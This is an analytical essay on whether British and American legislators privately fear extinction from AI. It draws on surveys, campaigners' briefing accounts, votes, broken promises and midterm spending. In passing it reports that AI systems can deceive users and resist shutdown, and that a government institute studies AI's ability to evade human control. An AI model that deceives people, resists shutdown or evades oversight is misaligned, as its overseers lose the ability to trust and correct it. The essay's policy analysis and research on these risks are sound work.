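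The closest evidence on MPs' private views is Appraise's *MP survey 2023*. YouGov surveyed 108 MPs online, about a sixth of the Commons, for Appraise, a network for people who work on AI policy, between 3 and 31 May 2023. Of these, 44 per cent felt optimistic about AI and 23 per cent felt they understood what it meant for citizens and society. The topics Appraise lists include jobs, fairness, disinformation and online safety, but not extinction. The Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction on 30 May, so most of the MPs had probably answered before it appeared.

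The MPs were most negative about matters close to their work. Carter's *What Do MPs Currently Trust AI to Do — And Not Do?* reports that two thirds were uncomfortable with the spread of AI-generated content. Carter's *Only 6% of MPs Confident in Existing UK Regulators to Govern AI* reports that only 6 per cent thought existing regulators had the expertise to govern AI, and that the two main parties hardly differed. More than three quarters of MPs did not claim to understand AI's implications, so many probably had no settled view on extinction to reveal or hide.

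The closest survey question about members of Congress was put to their aides. Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* is a regular survey of senior staff, who sign up to take part and answer anonymously. In 2023 the pollsters asked how important it was "to the member of Congress you work for" that Congress prioritise legislation on the potential risks of AI development. Sixty-three per cent said it was important, with 71 per cent of Democratic aides and 55 per cent of Republican aides saying so. Aides could have taken those risks to mean anything from deepfakes to extinction. Only 13 per cent thought Congress was likely to regulate AI that year, the same share as for cannabis banking.

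By December, Punchbowl News (2023) was presenting the 63 per cent as aides who themselves believed Congress should pass such legislation, although the original question was about their employers. An aide may know a member's views better than anyone outside the office, but may also attribute their own opinions to the member.

These samples can also be small. Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill November 2025 Edition* (2025) is based on 85 aides. Even with a random sample of that size, a result near 50 per cent could be wrong by about 11 points in either direction, and this panel of volunteers is not a random sample. The pollsters asked these aides whether Congress would override state AI rules in 2026, and a quarter thought it likely. The same question is the only one about AI in *The Canvass 2025* (2025), Punchbowl News' review of the whole year.

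Another survey does suggest that many Republican aides disagreed with President Trump about who should regulate AI. According to HillFaith's *HILL STAFF VIEWS*, 57 per cent of aides wanted a mixture of federal and state regulation, while 37 per cent wanted federal regulation alone, as Trump did. Republican aides favoured the mixture as often as Democratic ones. The Institute for Family Studies' *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (February 2026) put the number of congressional aides at 12,000, but neither page gives the sample size. Republican aides might also disagree with Trump about extinction, but nobody asked them about it.

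The survey closest to the subject was of national security professionals. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank whose subjects include existential threats from technology, questioned 111 of them between late April and mid-July 2026, according to Cybersecurity Dive. In the institute's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, 61 per cent put the probability of a catastrophe caused by AI at or above the level at which they would push for action. The survey closed almost two months before Jacob Coxon's resignation, so the September alarm cannot explain the result.

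Mauro (2026), in *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, calls the survey the first of its kind. Its 61 per cent figure combines two judgements, how likely a catastrophe is and how much risk is tolerable. Someone who puts the chance at 1 per cent and would act at 0.5 per cent counts the same as someone who puts it at 50 per cent. A catastrophe also need not kill everyone, and a group of security specialists does not represent a legislature well.

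#### How a better survey might work

Anonymity might not be enough to make politicians candid, since a worried MP may not trust the pollster. For sensitive subjects, researchers sometimes use a list experiment. Half the respondents read four harmless statements and report only how many they agree with. The other half do the same with those four statements plus a sensitive one, such as "I worry that AI could cause human extinction". If the first group agrees with 2.0 statements on average and the second with 2.3, then about 30 per cent of respondents agree with the sensitive statement, but nobody can tell which respondents they are.

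The method needs more participants than a legislature can easily provide. If a pollster divided 108 MPs into two groups of 54, and the number of statements they agreed with had a standard deviation of 1, the estimate of 30 per cent would have a margin of error of about 38 percentage points. Even if all 650 MPs took part, the margin would be about 15 points. An ordinary anonymous question would give a more precise estimate, but MPs might answer it less honestly.

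### One Democrat's doubts

In September 2026, when dozens of members were calling for action, the ranking Democrat on a committee told Solender that Coxon was wrong. The lawmaker, who asked for anonymity to speak candidly about AI, added that people who make such extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility.

It is not entirely clear what the lawmaker was rejecting. Coxon's claim was about what AI developers believed, and two former colleagues had confirmed it, so the lawmaker probably meant that the developers were mistaken. The lawmaker may have objected to the early date, since someone who finds extinction by 2030 absurd may still think it possible by 2060.

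The lawmaker did think Congress needed "a better handle" on AI, and supported a select committee because it "would be a waste" to have staff learn extensively about AI when the committee could do that work. So the lawmaker had rejected the warning without studying the arguments, and was judging it largely by the people who make it, as Bernie Sanders does when he trusts the experts.

Nothing shows that this person had told the public anything different. Without a public statement of alarm, this is a case of hiding doubt rather than feigning alarm. The request for anonymity suggests that dismissing Coxon openly would have been awkward that week, though politicians also ask for anonymity out of habit. One quotation also cannot show how many colleagues agreed. A reporter covering a panic has good reason to look for a dissenter, and readers cannot know how many people Solender called before finding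 this one.

Private disagreement may also have little to do with extinction. Some of the objections to the select committee, for example, were about jurisdiction.

### What briefers have seen

Campaigners' accounts are the main source for the opposite possibility, that politicians are more worried than they admit. In the account ControlAI published in May 2025, Leticia García Martínez recalls taking notes so frantically that a parliamentarian became slightly uneasy. She thought the parliamentarian might have said something not meant to be shared widely. She doesn't disclose the remark, so readers can't tell whether it was about extinction risk.

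Her two accounts mostly describe politicians' unfamiliarity with AI. Parliamentarians were very surprised, for example, to learn that when an AI system deceives its users or resists shutdown, no engineer has programmed it to. Neither account quotes a politician who admits to fearing extinction but is afraid to say so in public.

Reports from Washington are similar. García Martínez quotes an American advocate, who writes as Mass_Driver, on meetings with congressional offices. In December 2024, at least five offices, some of them on the Judiciary Committee, were surprised that existing whistleblower laws did not cover AI developers. In February 2025, a representative did not know that people cannot readily interpret how large language models work. That April, the director of a district office asked for material to help explain what a data centre is. These offices probably did not yet know enough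 about AI to be hiding a fear of superintelligence.

Another advocate, Orpheus16, who had written about discussing AI risk with congressional staff in 2023, described more awareness. Commenting beneath ControlAI's account, Orpheus16 said that policymakers increasingly understood the problem "at least a bit" and were more confused about the solutions. If so, some American policymakers had understood the argument well over a year before the alarm of September 2026. Ignorance then cannot explain all of their silence before that date, though they may not have believed the argument's conclusion.

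Some politicians stay quiet because they feel helpless. García Martínez describes people who ask how governments could manage something as powerful as AI when they have failed even to remove videos of suicides from the internet. Such people may be worried and unafraid of ridicule, but they see little use in speeches about a problem they don't expect anyone to solve.

Other politicians had already spoken openly about the dangers of AI. Peter Kyle, then the British technology secretary, told the Munich Security Conference in 2025 that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic" and had to be avoided at all costs. According to *What Washington Says About AGI*, Ted Lieu has said that AI could "destroy the world, literally". Kyle did not go as far as to warn of extinction, but backbenchers are unlikely to have thought the whole subject unmentionable when a cabinet minister could say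 this in public.

### The forecast about the word "extinction"

When ControlAI first showed its campaign statement to a number of staffers and MPs, they told García Martínez that nobody would sign a statement containing the word "extinction". She found this discouraging and sometimes believed them. By February 2026, more than 100 parliamentarians had supported the statement. This is the briefers' best evidence that politicians misjudge what their colleagues will do.

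Some of the forecasters were MPs, and they expected their colleagues to be more reluctant than they turned out to be. A worried MP who shared that expectation would have had a reason to keep quiet. García Martínez had mentioned the warning in May 2025, long before the campaign had 100 supporters, so she did not invent it later to improve a success story. But she does not say how many people she consulted, and a campaigner who has succeeded is likely to remember the doubters well.

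A single signature was also enough to disprove the prediction. A more cautious prediction that few MPs would sign would have been about right, although most MPs had never had a briefing. The forecasters may have imagined colleagues giving the warning in their own words instead of attributing it to experts. They may also have been right about the conditions at the time, since the first supporters thought signing was riskier than later ones did.

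The failed forecast therefore suggests that some people in Westminster overestimated how much the word would put politicians off, but it does not show that the signatories had been worried all along.

### Whether a briefing reveals a belief or creates one

Most of the politicians García Martínez met were only somewhat familiar with AI, so her briefings probably created more concern than they uncovered. A member who first learns from a briefing that engineers do not write an AI system's behaviour line by line, for example, was not previously hiding a fear based on that fact. If the briefings did create the concern, the signatories would still be sincere, but their earlier silence would have had little to do with preference falsification, because they had no alarm to conceal.

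She also saw only the politicians who agreed to meet her. By February 2026 she had held about 59 briefings for MPs' offices. Suppose each was for a different MP and half of those MPs signed. Support in the Commons would then be about 5 per cent if none of the other 591 MPs would have signed after a briefing, and about 95 per cent if all of them would have. Both extremes are implausible, but narrowing the range requires an assumption about the MPs who did not reply.

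Politeness and self-interest make the accounts harder to interpret. García Martínez discounts compliments. She tests new arguments on staffers first because she finds them more candid than legislators about what they don't understand. Self-interest is harder to correct for, because ControlAI needs supporters and donors to believe that its briefings work. Her reports of ignorance and dismissive reactions are more credible than her reports of enthusiasm, since a campaigner has less reason to exaggerate them, although reports of ignorance also help justify more briefings.

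ControlAI could measure how much concern its meetings create by randomising their order. It could take 100 politicians who had accepted an invitation and brief a randomly chosen half first. Before the other half had their meetings, an independent pollster would put the same anonymous questions to all 100. If 50 per cent of the briefed group and 20 per cent of the unbriefed group feared extinction, then about 20 per cent were already worried and the briefing had added about 30 percentage points. Asking again six months later would show whether the fear lasted. The results would apply only to politicians who accept such invitations, but they would be better evidence of private belief than anecdotes are.

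Politicians' recollections could reveal what they thought before campaigners approached them. However, Lord Fairfax recalls an early interest in AI and Andy Burnham recalls a ministerial post, so neither account shows a hidden fear of extinction. No legislator seems to have said after leaving office that they had hidden such a fear or pretended to have one. Such admissions become easier in retirement, so some may come from members who leave Congress in January.

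### Mistakes about other people's opinions

Political scientists have measured the kind of mistake that ControlAI's forecasters seem to have made, but on other subjects. Mildenberger and Tingley's *Beliefs about Climate Beliefs* (2019) used six surveys that asked the public, political elites and intellectual elites in the United States and China for their own views on climate change and their estimates of what others thought. Every group underestimated how many people held pro-climate views. People also tended to assume that others agreed with them, so those who doubted climate change made the largest underestimates. In an experiment, support for climate policy rose after participants learned that more people were concerned about climate change than they had thought.

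That experiment is the closest measured parallel to ControlAI's list of supporters, which also shows people that others agree. It suggests that such information can change what people are willing to support, as well as what they are willing to say. But Mildenberger and Tingley could identify an underestimate because they had surveyed the people whose views others were guessing. Nobody has done such a survey of legislators on extinction risk. Worried MPs may underestimate how many colleagues share their concern, or they may be right that few do.

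Aides make similar mistakes about voters. For *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (2019), Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes surveyed about 100 senior congressional staff in 2016. They asked each aide to estimate what share of constituents supported each of five policies, including limits on carbon emissions and background checks for gun buyers, then compared the answers with estimates from large opinion polls. About nine in ten aides underestimated support for background checks. The average aide also thought only a minority of constituents wanted carbon regulation, when a majority did. Aides who relied more on conservative and business groups for information made larger errors.

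These aides were guessing about hundreds of thousands of strangers, and they presumably know their own employers much better. Their mistakes therefore don't discredit the Punchbowl survey, in which aides described their members' views. The mistakes are more relevant to the advice ControlAI received from staffers, who were predicting what politicians in many other offices would do. An aide who hears mainly from technology companies may also think that few constituents worry about AI, and advise a member to avoid the subject.

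The largest of these studies, Broockman and Skovron's *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites* (2018), surveyed 3,765 state legislative politicians in 2012 and 2014 about opinion in their districts on nine issues. Politicians in both parties greatly overestimated support for conservative policies, Republicans more than Democrats. Broockman and Skovron suggest this may be because Republican citizens were especially likely to contact legislators, who then assumed the people they heard from were representative of their districts.

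These three studies measured politicians' mistakes about what other people believe, not whether politicians were lying about their own beliefs. Such mistakes can give a politician a reason to lie or keep quiet. Politicians could overestimate or underestimate how worried others are about AI. More and more constituents have used ControlAI's online tool to email their MPs about superintelligence, while people who are not worried have no reason to write. An MP who judges opinion by these emails could easily overestimate how many voters fear extinction, and sound more alarmed in public than he is.

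## Comparing words with votes, promises and money

Without a confidential survey, the best evidence of what legislators believe is what they have been willing to give up. A sponsor gives up very little by introducing a bill that has no chance of passing, because no company will have to obey it. Alex Sobel's bill to ban superintelligence had no chance of passing, although the Commons had scheduled its second reading for Friday 13 November 2026, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*.

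Defying somebody powerful is riskier. A party leader can withhold committee seats, a president can endorse a primary challenger, and a donor can pay for the challenger's advertisements. But defiance is evidence of a belief in extinction risk only if the dispute is about that risk. A senator may defy the president over AI to protect children or states' rights, whether or not the senator fears extinction.

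### The Senate's vote of 99 to 1

In 2025 Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into President Trump's budget bill, and the House passed the bill. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium (Hendrix 2025, *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote*).

The Senate's 99-1 vote to strip the AI moratorium from Trump's tax bill looked like defiance. Microsoft, Meta and other large technology companies had made the moratorium their top priority, and the White House advisers Michael Kratsios and David Sacks supported it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025).

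The reasons senators gave for striking the AI moratorium had little to do with catastrophe. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, Maria Cantwell, who co-sponsored the amendment, said states could fight robocalls and deepfakes and make laws for safe autonomous vehicles. Route Fifty's *Senate overwhelmingly passes amendment removing state AI moratorium* (2025) quotes Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, as saying Congress would not "sell out our kids and local communities" to enrich technology billionaires. The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025) reports that the few Republicans who first broke with their colleagues were worried about deepfakes, jobs and the rights of state governments. Loss of control was not among these reasons, although members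 of the House China committee had discussed it only six days earlier.

Even if the vote had been about catastrophe, it would have revealed little about individual senators' beliefs, because 99 of them voted the same way. Suppose that 30 of the 100 senators think the risk of extinction is serious, and that all 30 voted to remove the moratorium, along with 69 of the other 70. The chance that a senator who voted for the amendment thinks the risk is serious is then 30 in 99, or 30.3 per cent, compared with 30 per cent for any senator before the vote.

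The only senator to vote against the amendment was Thom Tillis, who also opposed the wider budget bill, according to Newser's *Big Bill's AI Regulatory Ban Was Shot Down 99-1*. Fourteen months later he publicly disagreed with Trump's claim that the AI threat was a hoax. Judged by the vote alone, one of the Republicans most willing to contradict the president about the danger would have seemed the least worried senator. The Republicans who voted for the amendment also took little risk in defying Trump, since a president can't easily punish 52 senators from his own party.

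Senators' actions before the vote are more informative, because the result was still in doubt. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, opposed the moratorium because it would undermine state laws on privacy and children's online safety. She then agreed with Ted Cruz, who had suggested the moratorium at a hearing in May, to shorten it to five years and exempt some state laws. The deal collapsed during the all-night session, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now*, and Blackburn helped lead the effort to remove the moratorium.

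One cynical explanation is that Blackburn was joining the stronger side, since 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors opposed the moratorium. Another possible explanation is that the compromise was badly drafted. Cantwell called it "Section 230 on steroids" because she thought it would give AI and social media companies a new shield against lawsuits and state regulation, according to IAPP's *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law as compromise falls through*. Blackburn had asked about musicians' pay at the 2023 hearings, so protecting people from technology companies was not a new cause for her. She seems fairly clearly sincere about that cause, but this doesn't show what she thinks of superintelligence.

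Cruz withdrew the compromise and blamed its failure on opponents who "hated the moratorium", including China and the governor of California. He then voted to remove his own proposal. By that point he was certain to lose however he voted, so voting with the majority does not show that he had changed his mind.

### Later fights over state laws

Since then the main attempts to override state laws have come from the executive branch, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and denied some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws. In March 2026 the White House asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed that federal law already overrode some state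 rules. None of these was a statute, so members of Congress could praise or condemn them without voting.

The bills in Congress divided people who wanted strong rules. In June 2026, Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte published a draft bill that would limit state regulation for three years. A safety group complained that it did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A member might vote against such a bill out of indifference to the danger, or because they think the bill is too weak to reduce it.

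Federalism also complicates the comparison. On 22 November the National Governors Association, which represents governors of both parties, asked Congress to oversee risks of national and international scope and leave states free to protect consumers, workers and children (PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*). Doug Fiefia, a Republican Utah legislator, argued for a similar division at a conference on 1 December. He wanted the federal government to deal with catastrophic risks but opposed broad preemption because "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

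A legislator who fears superintelligence might vote for preempting state AI laws if the federal law required serious testing, and against it if the federal law put nothing in their place. A legislator who worries only about deepfakes might vote the same way as the first in both cases. To use such votes as evidence of concern about extinction, a researcher would need to find a bill on which the two would vote differently.

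### Labour's promise of binding rules

British ministers have more control over what Parliament votes on, so a broken promise is harder for them to excuse. In February 2024 Peter Kyle, who later became technology secretary, said a Labour government would legally require AI companies to share testing data, according to Bird & Bird's *Labour's plans for AI regulation in the King's speech*. Labour's manifesto that summer promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models".

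The wording became weaker within weeks of the election. In the King's Speech of July 2024, which set out the new government's legislative programme, ministers said they would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation". The programme had more than 35 bills, but Coulter reported in *Britain's new government aims to regulate most powerful AI models* that the government did not propose a specific law on AI. A draft was supposed to be ready by the end of the year. About 20 months after the speech there was still no bill or consultation, according to *The upcoming King's Speech*, an opinion article in Computer Weekly. The next King's Speech, on 13 May 2026, covered digital identity, health data and facial recognition but did not include an AI bill (Jones, 2026, *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*).

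Andy Burnham became prime minister in July. At the Labour conference that autumn, his AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, claimed that Britain had already effectively banned superintelligence, because the country lacked the energy and data centres to build it and copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. He said he was not going to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". John Buyers, a lawyer quoted by Breese (2026) in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, thought Narayan was overstating the law. A developer who trains a model on unlicensed material risks a civil lawsuit from the owners, but that is not a ban on training. Narayan's argument also does not explain the change since 2024, when most of the companies in the manifesto's "handful" were already American.

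On 19 October the government tabled an amendment to the cyber security bill, the same bill it had declined to use for Sobel's shutdown power. Observers disagree about how much the amendment would do. Smith's opinion article *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026) describes very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require tests and impose sanctions. Miller's *Cyber security*, written from an AI company's point of view, describes a power to gather information after an incident caused by a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. When the MP Chi Onwurah asked for an example of what the clause would cover, the minister said he might have to write to her.

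Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reported that secondary legislation and a consultation with industry would follow, so much of the clause's effect depends on rules that ministers have yet to write. The clause brings loss of control into a government bill, but even on the broader reading it covers AI only through AI's effect on essential networks, which makes it a partial step towards what the manifesto promised.

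Some Labour MPs want their government to go further. Seven of the 11 members listed in the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) are Labour MPs. The report, published on 18 November, called for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session and a regulator that could pause dangerous training and stop a model's release (summarised in the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*). Twelve days later, Burnham gave his own warning to the Liaison Committee. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four guardrails for other countries to agree to, along with a new Cabinet committee on AI that he would chair. He still had not committed to a new law, as Khan (2026) complained in *The UK Is Dangerously Unprepared For AI*.

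#### What unkept promises usually mean

Robert Thomson, Terry Royed, Elin Naurin and colleagues (2017), in *The Fulfillment of Parties' Election Pledges*, checked whether parties kept more than 20,000 pledges from 57 election campaigns in 12 countries. Parties that entered government were much more likely to see their pledges fulfilled than parties that did not, and those that governed alone did best. A coalition party's pledge was more likely to be fulfilled if the party held the post of prime minister or if one of its partners had made a similar promise. This suggests that parties often fail to keep promises because they lack the power to, whatever they intended.

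That explanation doesn't apply much to Labour, which governs alone with a large majority in the Commons. It applies better to Democrats in Congress, who didn't control the agenda in 2025 and 2026 and from January will have to share power with a president who has called the threat a hoax. If they fail to pass a ban on superintelligence by 2028, that will be very weak evidence that its sponsors didn't mean it.

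Labour still has time to keep its promise, because the next general election need not take place until 2029. Changed evidence could also explain Burnham's position. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* quotes the Financial Times calling AI a "largely peripheral" issue for him when he took office, and another writer who thought it took a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions and the letter from the AI Security Institute to engage him fully. But changed evidence can't explain the two years of delay, because the evidence of danger kept growing while the promise became weaker.

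In *Burnham, neoliberalism and AI*, the left-wing critic Frank Hansen contrasts Labour's manifesto with the "Regulating for Growth" bill that replaced an AI bill. He blames the influence of American technology companies and Labour's desire for growth. Ministers' statements support at least the part about growth. Ministers may still have sincerely judged that regulation would do more harm than good, but the government has never told voters that it changed its mind about the manifesto.

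Public spending, however, is some evidence of sincerity. In October the government set aside an extra £120 million for the AI Security Institute and £100 million for a laboratory to detect biological threats (AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*). The money had many other possible uses, so ministers who thought the subject was science fiction would probably have spent less. They could have had other reasons, though, since cyberattacks and pandemics would justify much of this spending by themselves.

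Darren Jones, a Labour MP, argued in an open letter about superintelligence that governments had to step in whether or not the warnings were sincere, according to Mondaq.

### Campaign money in 2026

In the United States, legislators who wanted to regulate AI in 2026 also had to consider super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, which started in August 2025, received money from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Stan (2026, *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*) writes that such committees aim to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who promote them. A rival network, Public First, formed a few months later. Dario Amodei gave it $1 million, and Anthropic gave millions more to an associated non-profit on condition that it not spend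 the money on elections (Sledge, 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*).

The table uses figures from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Public First's total is the group's own.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Wants | Light federal regulation | Stricter regulation |
| Spent on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
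| Spent on Alex Bores | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |
| Congressional candidates elected | 41 of 48, with two races uncalled | 10 of 17 |

Bores, who wrote New York's AI law as a state legislator, lost a Democratic primary for Congress in Manhattan in June. Public First spent nearly twice as much to help him as Leading the Future spent to stop him, so supporting regulation brought him a great deal of money, even though the race seemed to show other politicians the risk of regulating AI. Sledge's count from federal records, made before the general election, puts the two networks' spending on the race slightly lower, at $21.3 million. That was more than two fifths of the $50.7 million they spent on all the primaries.

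OpenAI employees objected so strongly to Bores's defeat that Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million. The committees then largely avoided close races. Only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races when Sledge published the analysis on 29 October. Many of Leading the Future's candidates had safe seats, so its 41 victories are little evidence of its influence.

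The network's most expensive general election candidate, the Republican senator Darline Graham, lost in South Carolina, a state that Trump had won by 18 points (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). NDTV Profit puts the network's spending on Graham at more than $4.1 million, while Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, report $4.8 million, spent through a closely linked committee. Republicans did badly across the country, so Graham might have lost even without the AI industry's support.

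By the autumn, attacking AI companies was popular. In NBC's exit poll, two thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. In a victory speech, the Georgia Democrat Jon Ossoff described technology tycoons who built bunkers while warning that their own product "risks human extinction". He may share the fear, but the sentence is mainly an attack on the tycoons, and it won't have lost him many votes. A legislator who favoured strict rules in the spring, when the super PAC network Leading the Future said it had commitments of $140 million, took a bigger risk. The network still had $34 million shortly before the election, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), so it could make such positions risky again in 2028.

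Taking a group's money does not show that a politician agrees with it. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, a Florida Republican congressman running for governor, and he ended up supporting the state regulation its funders opposed. Opposing them looks like a sacrifice, but the group couldn't get back what it had already spent. On the other side of the debate, Representative Valerie Foushee of North Carolina won her primary with more than $1.6 million from Public First. After the general election, she promised to regulate chatbots and demand transparency from AI companies. She may have thought about extinction too, but Public First's support doesn't prove that she did.

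### Three legislators over time

A single act by a legislator can have many explanations, but putting the legislator's statements, bills and votes in chronological order makes some of those explanations less plausible.

**Josh Hawley**, a Republican, told the Senate in July 2023 that his nightmare was a few corporations running everything. On 1 July 2025 he was one of the 99 senators who voted against the moratorium. He and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act on 29 September 2025, and in September 2026 he pressed for a vote on it just after Trump called the threat a hoax.

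Hawley already had popular causes, such as children and jobs, for restraining technology companies, so he didn't need to write loss of control into a bill. That weakens the cynical explanation that he has always wanted to restrain these companies and has found a new argument for doing so. He may have learned from the witnesses he questioned in 2023. Contradicting the president also carried some political risk, though Hawley won a six-year term in 2024 and won't face voters again until after Trump has left office. The lack of a vote on the bill isn't evidence against Hawley's sincerity, because the bill is in Cruz's committee.

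**Lori Trahan**, a Democrat, worked with Obernolte on a June 2026 draft that limited state regulation, as did the FRONTIER Act they introduced on 23 July. The act covered only developers training models with more than 10^26 operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). On 16 September she joined the appeal for immediate action. On 19 November, two weeks after her party won the House, she published the outline that let stricter state laws stand and added audits of self-improving AI.

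The timing suggests that Trahan may have been following voters. She could also have compromised in June because Republicans controlled the House, then withdrawn the concession after they lost it. Or she may have responded to new evidence about the technology, since OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face in July. These explanations lead to different predictions for 2027, when she will need Republican votes in the Senate. If she gives up other parts of the bill to keep those audits, which few voters have heard of, she probably cares about them.

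**Peter Kyle, Labour.** Kyle became technology secretary in July 2024, five months after his promise about test data, and gave his Munich warning about loss of control in early 2025. He had not introduced a bill when Liz Kendall replaced him in September 2025.

Kyle had more power than Hawley or Trahan, but a secretary of state needs the prime minister's agreement and a place in the legislative programme to introduce a bill. He may have asked for one and been refused. His later speeches wouldn't show this, because ministers have to defend the government's decisions in public. Giving up his post over the missing bill would have been strong evidence of sincerity, but he might reasonably have thought he could do more about AI by staying. Cabinet papers could show whether he argued for the bill, though the government normally keeps them closed for 20 years.

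## Whether existential warnings make an AI policy agenda last

Peter Kyle had not produced an AI bill by the time he left the technology department, but the institute he renamed in February 2025 continued to test AI models after his departure. Governments often keep organisations they would not have created, because closing one takes effort and the people who rely on it object. How long a warning about AI influences policy therefore depends heavily on which organisations officials set up while people are still paying attention to it.

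### How attention fades or turns into policy

Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, argued that American public attention to a domestic problem usually goes through five stages. At first, only experts and interest groups worry. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, who also become confident that society can solve the problem quickly. People gradually learn what a solution would cost and who would pay. They then grow discouraged or bored, and their attention moves to another problem. In the last stage, the issue attracts only occasional interest.

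Extinction risk from AI partly fits this pattern. Downs thought the cycle was most likely for problems that most people do not suffer from, that benefit somebody powerful, and that are no longer exciting. Nobody has yet suffered the feared harm, and many people profit from AI or like using it. But AI keeps producing exciting news, which could start the cycle again.

Downs also thought that organisations created during an alarm "almost always persist". His example was the Office of Economic Opportunity, which President Lyndon Johnson's government set up to fight poverty. Congress replaced it in 1975 and abolished its successor in 1981, though some of the original office's programmes, such as Head Start for young children, still exist.

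Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, tested the idea on 2,071 changes to American federal organisations between 1933 and 1982. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade. Where they could compare the periods before and after a peak, activity was on average 66 per cent higher afterwards. A new organisation was typically replaced by another body working on a similar problem, which they call succession. They warn that an organisation can change without its policy changing, and vice versa, so a change of organisation is little proof of a change in policy.

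The political scientist John Kingdon offered a reason why so much attention produces no policy. *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, by DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, summarises his framework, in which problems, proposals and politics develop separately and a policy window is a brief chance to join them. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) add that most windows close before anyone can use them, so a proposal may have to exist before politicians become interested. *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Signé, 2026) reviews later research that divides the window into two stages. An idea first gets onto the agenda, and then has to survive vetoes and the balance of party votes to become law. The alarm of September 2026 took AI safety through the first stage in Congress, but the Senate talks stalled in the second.

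In *Reforms at Risk*, the political scientist Eric Patashnik argues that lasting reforms break up the arrangements that served the old policy and change the politics around it. In *The Struggle to Remake Politics*, Patashnik and Zelizer list ways a new law can fail to take root: it may give people too little to defend, leave its opponents' institutions intact, or pass by a narrow margin. In research they cite, a spending programme has a 1 per cent chance of ending in each of its first ten years, so about 90 in 100 would last the decade. The risk is higher when a Congress with a different partisan make-up inherits the programme.

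Under this theory, a policy to prevent extinction is politically weak because it would benefit everyone, so no particular group has a special reason to defend it. Patashnik and Zelizer think such reforms can still last, as the Clean Air Act did, if they shift power between institutions or give some group of service providers an income to protect. In AI policy, those providers would be auditors, testing companies and government scientists.

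### The British institute

In a speech in October 2023, Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, repeated the Center for AI Safety's statement and said that in the most unlikely but extreme cases humanity could lose control of AI completely. He also told people not to lose sleep over it, said he would not rush to regulate, and announced an AI Safety Institute. A week later he hosted a summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries, including China, and the European Union signed a declaration that mentioned possible catastrophic harm.

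In April 2023, five weeks before the Center for AI Safety published its statement, ministers announced £100 million for a taskforce to help Britain build and adopt AI models safely. The subject was not new to them, since an open letter calling for a pause had appeared in March. Under its chair, the investor Ian Hogarth, the taskforce concentrated on the dangers of the most advanced models before becoming the institute. The warnings probably had more effect on how officials spent the first £100 million than on the decision to provide it.

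Labour kept the institute when it took power in July 2024. Seven months later Kyle renamed it the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced a new team to study criminal misuse with the Home Office, and listed biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse among the institute's subjects. The institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. But Kyle said its work "won't change", and Hogarth said its focus had always been security. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, said in The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* that he was deeply concerned.

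The announcement did not mention AI systems escaping human control. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, that risks might also come "from the models themselves" and that the country could not afford to ignore them. He emphasised criminals to the public but told a specialist committee that the older worry remained. The institute seems to have kept working on it. In a written question from March 2026, which Westminster Brief reproduces, the questioner describes the institute as researching AI's ability to evade human control. Baroness Lloyd had told the Lords much the same in January.

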